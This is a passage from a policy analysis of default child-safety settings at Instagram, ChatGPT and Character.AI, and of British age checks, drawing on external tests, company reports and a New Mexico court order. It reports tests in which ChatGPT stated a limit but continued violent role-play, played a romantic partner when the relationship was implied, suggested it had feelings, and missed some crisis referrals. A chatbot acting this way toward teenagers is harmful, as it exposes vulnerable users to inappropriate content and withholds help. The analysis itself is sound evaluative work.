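Parents are likely to be confused, and some are not sure whether their teenager uses chatbots. Each product has its own settings, and a parent can learn little about the risk from a term such as "memory". Many parents will also have no settled view on whether a chatbot should remember what their child said last week, so they will be open to persuasion.

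Teenagers are more likely to know what they want, and those who dislike a default may leave it without any encouragement from the company.

### Defaults anyone can leave and locked defaults

Locking the default deals with part of this problem. If only a parent can lift a time limit, an impatient teenager can't remove it at midnight, and a company gains nothing by persuading the child alone. California's 2026 law on chatbots for children relies partly on such defaults. In pension research, Choi and colleagues similarly suggest making it harder to withdraw savings when people change jobs, because the impatience that makes automatic enrolment useful also leads people to spend the money as soon as they can withdraw it.

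Even when only a parent can turn off a safeguard, the company can still press the parent to do so through the child. A teenager who sees a message saying that a parent's permission would unlock better homework help could ask for it repeatedly. The parent may then agree just to stop being asked, as many bank customers did with overdraft coverage.

Willis considers several rules that would make a default harder to undermine. Regulators could forbid firms from forcing a choice, rewarding people for leaving the default, or repeatedly asking those who have refused. They could also require people to try the default before leaving it. American rules already do this for some expensive mortgages, where borrowers must pay their property tax and insurance through the lender for a year before they can opt out. A chatbot rule could make families wait a few weeks before lifting a restriction, to give parents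 time to see whether it causes real difficulty.

Such rules have drawbacks. Officials would have to keep up with new sales tactics, and American free-speech law limits how far they can control marketing. A long wait would also burden families with good reasons to change a setting, such as one whose 17-year-old needs long sessions for a school project. Willis concludes that a default will rarely protect people when firms are determined to undo it, unless the law also restricts what those firms can do to people who opt out. For a chatbot, that would mean keeping some protections, such as the ban on sexual conversations with children, even after a parent has lifted the time limit.

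## Instagram: optional parental supervision and automatic teen accounts

Instagram, Meta's photo and video app, has tried both optional and automatic safeguards for its teenage users. In March 2022 it gave parents optional tools for supervising a teenager's account. In September 2024 it began placing teenagers in restricted "Teen Accounts" automatically. The comparison is imperfect because supervision lets a parent watch and limit a child's use, while Teen Accounts mainly restrict contact and content.

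### Take-up of the optional tools

According to Meta, the first supervision tools let parents see how long their teenager spent on Instagram, set time limits, and get a notice when the teenager reported an account or post. Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision turned on by the end of 2022. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and the tools were only nine months old at that point. But take-up was no better at Snapchat, which had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its tools.

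In the earlier notation, c was below 0.1 for Instagram's supervision tools. Even a perfect tool would prevent less than a tenth of the harm if teenagers at risk were as likely as others to have a supervising parent. They were probably less likely, since a parent who finds and sets up such a tool is already attentive.

### What Teen Accounts turned on

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a critical report published in September 2025 by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes the settings at launch. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* describes a content setting the company added in October 2025. The table shows the main settings and who can loosen them.

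| Automatic setting | What it does | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Private account | Only followers the teenager has accepted can see their posts | Under 16: a parent. Aged 16–17: the teenager, unless a parent supervises the account |
| Message limits | Only people the teenager follows or is connected to can message them | Same |
| Sleep mode | Mutes notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | Same |
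| Daily reminder | Tells the teenager to close the app after 60 minutes | Same |
| 13+ content setting | Hides posts such as those with strong language or risky stunts | Under 18: a parent |

The original settings were therefore locked defaults for younger teenagers but ordinary defaults for those aged 16 and 17. The content setting is locked for everyone under 18. Meta says parents can allow a teenager to loosen it only if they have enabled supervision. A teenager who wants it off must first persuade a parent to set up the tool that most parents had ignored, so the restriction now stays in place when parents do nothing.

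The default time settings do not stop a teen from using Instagram. The 60-minute reminder is only a warning, and sleep mode mutes notifications but leaves the app open. A parent who wants Instagram to shut at 10 pm has to turn on optional supervision and block access for those hours.

The content setting also blocks searches for terms such as "alcohol" and "gore", and stops teenagers from following accounts that regularly share unsuitable material. Meta applied the same standard to its AI chatbots, which should not give teenagers answers that would seem out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and over. Parents can choose a stricter version, Limited Content, which also removes comments. Meta first introduced the setting in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, then extended it worldwide in June 2026 and added it to Facebook and Messenger.

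Meta hoped that the comparison with films would reassure parents. It has since corrected the announcement twice, most recently after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which is responsible for American film ratings. Meta now states that the MPA neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. In a survey that Meta commissioned, 95% of American parents of teenagers thought the new settings would be helpful. Such confidence could make parents less careful, as with child-resistant lighters.

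### Nine in ten stayed

Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reported that nine out of ten teenagers had remained in the 13+ setting since its launch. Teenagers cannot leave the setting on their own, so the figure may not reflect approval. If supervision is still about as rare as it was in 2022, only about one teenager in ten has a parent who could let them leave. The figure also doesn't separate teenagers who moved to a looser setting from those whose parents chose the stricter Limited Content setting.

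The figure also covers only teenagers whom Instagram has placed in the setting. Some give a false date of birth, and others keep a second account. Take a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers on Instagram, 20 of whom have registered as adults without Meta noticing. If 72 of the other 80 keep the default, Meta can truthfully report 90%. If 10 of those 72 also have a second account registered as an adult's, only 62 of the 100 have the protection whenever they use Instagram. Meta uses age prediction to apply some content protections to teenagers who claim to be adults, but in October 2025 it was still planning to extend more of its new protections to them.

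When New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children, the company spent considerable time in court on evidence that adolescents often worked to get around its age checks and other safety tools, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The ruling also cites a 2022 internal Meta presentation, which found signs of problematic use in 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week. If more than half of a group that size left a default, as many frequent overdrafters did, a company could still report that nine in ten teenagers had stayed.

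Teenagers who stay in the setting are not necessarily safer. The closest Meta comes to measuring results is a survey in which parents review posts that its apps have recommended to teenagers. In April 2026, fewer than 2% of the Facebook posts were judged inappropriate by a majority of parents. A post that 45% of parents objected to would not count towards that figure, and a teenager who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening could see three unsuitable ones without exceeding it. Meta had reported the same "fewer than 2%" for Instagram in September 2025, the month before it introduced the 13+ setting, so parents can learn little from the survey about what the setting changed.

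### The "Broken Promises" tests

Fairplay's report tested more directly whether the safeguards worked. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later testified for New Mexico, ran the first tests in March 2025. He repeated them in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group.

The researchers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47 of them. Of the other six, four were not mainly about safety and two did not suit the method. The researchers set up accounts posing as a teenager, a supervising parent, and an adult or another teenager trying to make unwanted contact. They left the teenage accounts on their default settings and tested them when new and again after two weeks. They tested each feature in ordinary use and tried to get around it, both as a teenager and as an outsider, recording the screen throughout.

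| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or avoidable with less than three minutes' effort | 30 |
| Yellow | Works, but with a serious limitation, such as being off by default | 9 |
| Green | Works as described | 8 |

Nine of the red features never appeared during testing and seemed to have been discontinued. The researchers could evade most of the rest easily or by accident. In March, an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the summer, but existing conversations stayed open. A filter for offensive words let a bullying message pass between two teenage accounts without any warning.

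The headline count makes the safeguards look worse than the evidence supports. Meta's list is a history of press releases, so it includes tools that the company had replaced or dropped, and the count gives a minor tool the same weight as the limits on messages. The three-minute rule shows that someone can get around a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers do. A few children could open the Palm N' Turn cap, yet it prevented most poisonings. But a teenager who gets around a safeguard can explain the trick to a whole class, which a toddler who opens a bottle cannot do. The report doesn't estimate how often teenagers come to harm. Fairplay is also not neutral, since the report campaigns for a federal law on children's online safety.

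Meta rejected the findings. It said the report misrepresented how its tools worked, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The researchers had not measured these outcomes, so both sides could be right. The messaging fault is harder to dismiss, because it concerned a central promise of Teen Accounts and lasted at least six months after the accounts launched.

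### The test Meta commissioned

Meta later asked Alice, a company formerly called ActiveFence that tests online safety systems, to evaluate the 13+ setting. Meta published the results in June 2026 as an "external assessment", though Alice was working for Meta. The announcement did not disclose how much Meta paid Alice.

Alice found 68% less mature content in Instagram's default setting than in the teenage version of a leading competitor, which Meta did not name. With Limited Content, the difference was 96%. Alice also found that teenagers could not choose a looser setting without a parent's permission. However, the restrictions missed a few accounts that regularly shared unsuitable material, and Meta's rules covered "subway surfing" but not the newer trend of riding on the outside of cars. Meta corrected both problems after Alice found them.

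A comparison with a competitor can show that teenagers see less mature content on one app without showing how much they see on either. If teenagers saw 50 mature posts a week on the competitor's app, they would still see 16 on Instagram. Alice also used Meta's own guidelines to decide what counted as mature.

These results do not contradict Fairplay's. Alice examined the content setting, which did not exist when Béjar and his colleagues ran their tests. About half the features in the earlier tests concerned unwanted contact, bullying and similar problems. Instagram may have become good at hiding unsuitable posts but still be poor at keeping strangers away from teenagers.

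### The New Mexico order

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, three-quarters of it for treatment, and to keep many safeguards in place for the state's under-18 users for five years.

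Much of the order preserves what Meta had already built. The judge credited the company with significant improvements during the lawsuit, but barred it from weakening them without the state's agreement or the court's permission. Otherwise, a company can drop a voluntary default whenever it wants, as the nine tools that were gone by the time of Fairplay's tests show.

Other parts go further than Teen Accounts did:

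- Teenagers aged 16 and 17 need a parent's consent to change the default safety settings, as younger ones already did.
- Meta must hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent allows the teenager to see it.
- Meta must stop push notifications overnight and during school hours, except for messages from people the teenager is connected to and urgent alerts.
- Teenagers may use Facebook and Instagram for no more than 90 hours a month in total. The order does not provide for parents to lift this limit.

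The limit on hours works out to about three hours a day, so most teenagers would never reach it. The heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month. They would have to cut their use by more than a third, although they could spend that time on TikTok or YouTube instead.

The judge also ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with anyone under 18, again with no exception for parental consent. Meta had described at length how teenagers evade its safety tools, and the judge was unimpressed that it then expressed "exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots.

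The judge left alone the features that critics consider most addictive: endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and recommendations. He accepted that they contribute to the harm, but thought an order against them could conflict with free-speech protections and with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It would also have put Meta at a disadvantage to its competitors. He relied on education instead. Teenagers will see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, new users will get a daily information screen for their first 30 days, and Meta must pay for a public campaign and school materials. He chose education because he believed the law prevented him from changing these features, not because he had evidence that banners work better. The label experiments described earlier give little reason to expect much from the banners.

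He called the age checks he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient", mainly because federal privacy law limits what a court can make Meta collect from children under 13. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators, asks them to require age verification.

The order's effects are still uncertain. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta would appeal and had no deadline for introducing the measures. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. By early December 2026, there were no reports of a stay or an appeal ruling.

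Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, but it doesn't have to report whether teenagers are better off. Zachary Ward, a witness for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts denied that research had established such a causal link, but the judge sided with Ward. His estimate covers all social media and uses survey data from 2023, the year before Teen Accounts began. It could serve as a baseline for judging Teen Accounts if someone repeats the survey and allows for other changes.

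### When a default stays on but does not protect

A teenager can keep the default limits on messages and still lose their protection. The limits allow messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected to. But Fairplay's researchers found that Instagram encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know. Once a teenager followed one of these adults, the adult could message them, even though the teenager had changed no settings and would count as having kept the default. In the earlier notation, k would be 1 and e could be close to zero. The New Mexico order forbids Meta from recommending a teenager's account to an unconnected adult, but does not forbid it from recommending adults to teenagers.

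Meta was in a good position to measure how well its content setting worked. For several months before June 2026, teenagers in four countries had the setting and those elsewhere did not. The company also has a survey about users' bad experiences, which Fairplay has urged it to use and publish. Meta could have asked teenagers in both groups the same questions before and after the change to estimate how much the setting reduced those experiences and how many teenagers kept it.

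## ChatGPT: from optional parental controls to a default teen version

OpenAI took less than a year to move ChatGPT from optional to automatic protection, as Meta had done with Instagram. In September 2025 it gave parents controls that worked only if their teenager agreed to link accounts. In January 2026 it began using software to identify and restrict users who seemed to be under 18. It launched ChatGPT for Teens, the automatic version for known and suspected minors, in August 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), outside testers sent the chatbot the same prompts before and after the August launch. No outsiders tested Instagram both before and after its change.

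### Controls that needed the teenager's agreement

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a first version that took effect only after a teenager accepted a parent's invitation to link accounts. Teenagers could also invite a parent. Linking the accounts automatically reduced the teenager's exposure to graphic content, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent could lift these default restrictions, but they applied only if the family chose to link accounts.

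Optional controls also let linked parents set hours when ChatGPT would not work, turn off its memory, voice mode or image generation, and keep their child's conversations from being used to train future models. If software detected signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviewed the case and contacted the parents if it saw acute distress.

All of these protections required the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked. The parent had to know about the controls, and the teenager had to agree to them. The teenager could later unlink the accounts, though OpenAI would notify the parent. Teenagers who told ChatGPT things they hid from their families had more reason than most to refuse, so at-risk teenagers were probably less likely than teenagers overall to have a linked parent. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney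 and Radesky, 2026) lists the number of linked families among the facts OpenAI had not disclosed.

By December 2025, OpenAI was also applying content protections to anyone who gave an age under 18 when signing up, whether or not a parent was involved. These protections still did not cover teenagers who had given a false date of birth.

### How age prediction works

Age prediction was meant to find those teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time, and their stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. Each clue is weak by itself. A maths teacher asks about the same algebra as a 13-year-old, and a nurse on night shifts is awake at the same hours as a teenager who can't sleep.

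OpenAI says it applies the safer settings when the software is unsure or has too little information. It also revises its predictions, so an account that has had the adult version for months can move to the teen version. The account keeps working, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An adult placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It gives OpenAI the person's date of birth or estimated age, but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who don't want software to guess their age from their habits can therefore avoid it if verification is available to them, but only by showing another company their face or identity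 document.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers were put in the teen version in early 2026. Some refuse to send a selfie to prove their age, and one wrote that they would sooner cancel their subscription.

Adults whom the software takes for teenagers know about the mistake and have a reason to correct it. A teenager taken for an adult gets no email and has little reason to complain, and their parents see nothing unusual. The error can last until the teenager turns 18 unless a later prediction corrects it.

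### What the error rates imply

OpenAI's announcement and help page do not include an error rate. The best available figure is second-hand. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan relays a Wall Street Journal report that the software classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Keegan doesn't say how this was measured or how often the software mistook adults for minors, and the software may have improved since.

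To see why both rates matter, suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the software catches 88% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. The 5% is invented for this example.

| | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 88 | 12 |
| 900 adults | 45 | 855 |

The software correctly identifies 95% of adults, but adults still hold a third of the restricted accounts because they outnumber minors nine to one. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so wrongly restricting 5% of adults could affect tens of millions of people. OpenAI could make the software stricter, but if it then caught 95% of minors and wrongly flagged 15% of adults, it would protect seven more minors and restrict 90 more adults for every 1,000 users.

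The example may also make the software look better than it is. Many minors give their real age, so the software doesn't need to find them. Suppose 70 of the 100 do. The other 30 are the hardest to find, because the software uses stated age as one of its clues, and theirs is false. If it catches half of them, 15 minors go without the teen version instead of 12, and three-quarters of the people it flags are adults. A single accuracy figure for all minors would not show this, so OpenAI should report separately how many minors the software finds among those who registered as adults.

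### What the teen version turns on

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT applies to accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers, not a separate app or model. Its conversation rules go beyond the ban on romantic language and claims of feeling described earlier. For example, the chatbot should not imply that it has a body or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic.

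Much of the launch was about homework. Study mode guides a pupil with hints and questions instead of giving the answer, and OpenAI added reminders to use it that appear when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut. A teenager or linked parent can also schedule Study Hours, during which new conversations start in Study mode.

| Feature | Setting at the start | Role of a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
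| Limits on role-play and on talking like a friend | On | None needed |
| Filter for sensitive content | On; the teenager cannot turn it off | None needed, but a parent can turn it off |
| Homework and break reminders | On | None needed |
| Study Hours | Off | A parent or the teenager can set them |
| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | A parent can set them only after linking |
| Memory and voice mode | Available | A parent can turn them off only after linking |
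| Alerts about signs of serious risk | Off | A parent receives them only after linking |

The August launch added to content protections that were already automatic. It also extended parental alerts to eating disorders, but as in 2025, the alerts depend on a linked account.

Defaults for personal data are also less protective than those for content. As with adults, OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, though the teenager or a parent can opt out. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a feature for connecting medical records and Apple Health data is on by default for eligible American teenagers, although they must sign in to a provider and give permission before it can collect any records. OpenAI does not currently show teenagers advertisements, and testers saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

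### How the institute tested it

The first round of tests ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. In both rounds, adults posed as teenagers on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, some of which were linked to a parent's account. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch. Before the second round, they confirmed that their accounts had the teen version.

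The largest set contained 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific health professional or a general medical service. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer something safer. The rating reflects how severe and how likely each harm is, so a few serious failures can outweigh many good answers.

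### What held and what got worse

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play. It had refused sexual role-play just as firmly in July, so those refusals cannot be attributed to the August launch. It generally did not help with self-harm or disordered eating, and most of its advice on friendship, family conflict and puberty suited the user's age. Clinicians judged much of what it told teenagers in crisis to be sound.

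Other boundaries were easier to cross. In some violent role-play, ChatGPT stated a limit but then continued the scene. It also played a romantic partner when the tester implied the relationship without naming it.

Crisis referrals were the most serious problem. The table gives the share of the 201 prompts on which ChatGPT did each of the following.

| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
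| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The institute's main finding was that the teen version missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. That was hardly worse than before, since the referral rate fell only from 77% to 74%, or about six prompts. The overall drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. These fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

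Answers became about half as long, and their average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. ChatGPT also stopped asking many of the questions that might have shown how much danger a teenager was in. Almost every crisis answer contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

The teen settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and safety), shows that the company began replacing ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August, after most of the first round of tests and 12 days before it announced the teen version. The institute acknowledges that its design cannot separate the effects of the new models from those of the new settings. The cause makes no difference to a teenager in crisis, but the results are only weak evidence that default protections made ChatGPT worse.

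The launch also did little to make ChatGPT talk less like a friend, although OpenAI had promised a specific change in this area. Testers sent 168 prompts about matters such as friendship and growing up, and most of the answers were much the same before and after the launch, some almost word for word. ChatGPT still described its own preferences and suggested that it enjoyed the conversations. It reliably told the teenager to speak to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

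### The dispute over parental alerts

For one test, the institute created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then held conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The conversations were explicit from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the other account produced two, each within an hour of testing on the topic, a clear improvement. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the crisis conversations continued.

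The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. OpenAI gave a different explanation, telling the institute that parent and teenage accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The company said most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

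The accounts that produced alerts had a long history and had been linked for a long time, so either explanation could be right. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute did not report how many such accounts there were. Repeating the test with new accounts linked a day in advance would largely settle the question.

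Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness in the product. A parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried would expect alerts that night. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the three hours only after the institute's tests.

OpenAI also disputed the findings on referrals. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's statement that its own, larger body of data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. Data from real conversations could be much better evidence than test prompts, but a rise in hotline displays doesn't establish that the teenagers who needed the information saw it. The institute also tested 30 prompts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder that its experts thought needed no crisis resource, and ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30.

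### Controls that a teenager could leave

Study Hours adds a short tag to each message during the times parents set. A teenager can delete the tag and get an ordinary answer, so the schedule does not prevent ChatGPT from doing their homework, even though parents may think it does. Study mode often offered a button marked "Show me the answer". With Study mode off, the new homework reminder appeared in 91% of tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch.

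OpenAI told Fried that it made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is reasonable for a study aid, and the company's help page accurately describes the feature as setting how new conversations start. But in this report's terms, Study Hours are an ordinary default, because the child can leave them even when a parent has set them.

Quiet Hours block the whole app, and testers could bypass them only by changing a setting on the device.

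Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each during a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several conversations. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation, so a teenager who keeps starting new ones could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing any.

### Accounts that stayed in the adult version

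To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, during and after school hours, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and needing a lift from a parent. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. Testers eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts still did not move.

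According to Fried, OpenAI responded that the software deliberately relies on several signals rather than on what a user says, and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some added protection, though less than in the teen version. The institute saw no change in content safeguards. Its test lasted seven days, so it cannot show that the software would have failed after 14. But an account can evidently spend a week in the adult version despite many signs that its user is a child, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer settings when in doubt.

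One reason to be slow is that people mention ages for many purposes. An adult may be writing a story with a 13-year-old narrator or asking a question for their child. But OpenAI could apply the full teen protections while it gathers more evidence and remove them if the user turns out to be an adult.

### Parents' false confidence

The institute worries most about what parents will believe. Fowler (2026), a member of the testing team, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI's marketing of the protections is itself a danger because it may persuade parents that ChatGPT is safe. This would be a lulling effect like the one in the cigarette lighter trial. Replies that acknowledge a child's age could have the same effect, since a parent who reads one may assume the teen protections are on when they are not.

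Neither the institute nor OpenAI has published data on what parents believe or whether they supervise less as a result. The concern is plausible, especially for alerts, because a parent who expects a warning may assume that nothing is wrong when none arrives. If OpenAI shut teenagers out, as the institute proposes, many would probably use another general chatbot, and the assessment did not test whether those are any safer.

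The institute also has ties to the company it criticised. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other firms whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses the institute's industry funding and says it has complete editorial independence. Such funding would more likely lead to a lenient rating than to the harshest one available.

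### OpenAI's own under-18 evaluations

OpenAI published its first evaluations specific to under-18s in the August system card. The company took difficult examples from real ChatGPT use, including attempts to get around its rules, and scored how well each model followed OpenAI's standards for teenagers. A score of 100% would mean no failures. The table compares the June version of the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its two replacements.

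| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI warns that these scores do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use, because it chose the cases for their difficulty. It also reports no statistically significant differences between the models, although the score for eating disorders rose by 17 points. With more than about 50 independent test cases, a rise that large would normally be significant. The table does not give the number of cases, so readers cannot judge how reliable the scores are.

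The self-harm score of 98.7% is compatible with the institute's findings on crisis referrals because the two tests use different criteria. OpenAI's evaluations look mainly for answers that break its rules, so an answer that refuses a dangerous request and responds kindly can pass. The psychiatrists working with the institute also wanted the answer to direct the teenager to help. The institute, too, found that ChatGPT seldom gave dangerous assistance. The gap on emotional reliance is harder to explain. OpenAI's score was 92%, while the institute found language throughout its tests suggesting that ChatGPT had feelings or was always available. OpenAI may count only more serious cases as failures.

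Another result in the system card fits the institute's findings better. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, not specific to teenagers, the new model scored 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the old one. OpenAI considered the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The result makes it somewhat more likely that the new model, rather than the teen settings, caused the decline in crisis support.

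In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, applied its boundaries for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each new model can change how well the teen version works, even if the settings stay the same, so a test of a chatbot may be out of date within weeks.

### The limits of adults posing as teenagers

The most reliable findings in the institute's assessment are those that would be the same no matter who typed the prompts. Anyone can delete the Study Hours tag, and the reading level of an answer does not depend on the reader's age.

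Age prediction is harder to test with new accounts because the software looks for the habits of real teenagers. Testers can mention school and log on in the afternoon, but they cannot easily reproduce months of homework, holidays and late nights. The software might identify actual children more accurately than it identifies testers, or less accurately, since few children mention as many signs of their age in one week as testers do.

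The crisis tests were similarly artificial. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions from a single account, which no real teenager would do. Such a test can show that ChatGPT sometimes fails to make a referral, but not how often a real teenager in crisis goes without one or whether those who see a hotline number call it. All the testing accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not test voice mode, image generation or group chats. It also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

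OpenAI could fill many of these gaps from its own records, while researchers can't responsibly fill them by asking children in distress to try out a chatbot. On the day OpenAI announced the teen version, Torney and Radesky asked how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts reached parents, and how often the system failed to send one. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that OpenAI had still not published data that would let outsiders check each feature.

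## Age checks and bans, and how adults and children get round them

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, went further than offering a teen version. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). A ban like this is the strictest default a company can set. Only proof of adulthood lifts it, so a parent who thinks their 16-year-old can handle the product cannot override it.

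Character.AI removed open-ended chat for teenagers but kept them as customers. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then planned to lower the limit in stages until the cut-off. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes the replacement features, which let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters. To judge age, the company combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Character.AI might use facial recognition and government ID if those methods were not enough. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but within a day Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks.

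A year later, there still appear to be no published figures on how many under-18s lost access, how many got past the checks, or which products the rest moved to. In the earlier notation, e is close to 1 for harm from the chats themselves, because a child who cannot start a conversation cannot be harmed by it. The ban's benefit therefore depends mainly on how many children it reaches (c), how many stay out (k), and what they use instead (b). There is much better evidence on all three for pornography sites and social media.

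### Britain's age checks

In July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring websites that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children away from it with effective age checks. Asking users to state their age does not count. Ofcom enforces the Act, and its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 32 services completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half. The most common method estimates a person's age from their face.

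Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The total includes sites with and without checks, so people moving between them cannot explain the fall. But it combines adults and children, and it misses anyone who turned on a virtual private network (VPN), software that can make a user appear to be in another country, before visiting. The number of people using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography.

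Ofcom has better evidence on younger children. It recorded the browsing of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% opened a pornography site, though 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Half of the children who opened one reached only sites with age checks, while the other half, about 4% of the whole sample, opened sites that showed pornography to anyone.

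Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, the best-known site, fell from 122 to eight, but one 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub now tried 25 different sites. Five children are too few to generalise from, but the boy's search shows how a check can work on one site without protecting a determined child.

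In June 2026, 26 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain were open to anyone, while 64 had age checks and ten blocked British users. The number of these sites with checks had been falling since January as unchecked sites became more popular. Enforcement can reduce the number of open sites. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since introduced checks or blocked British users.

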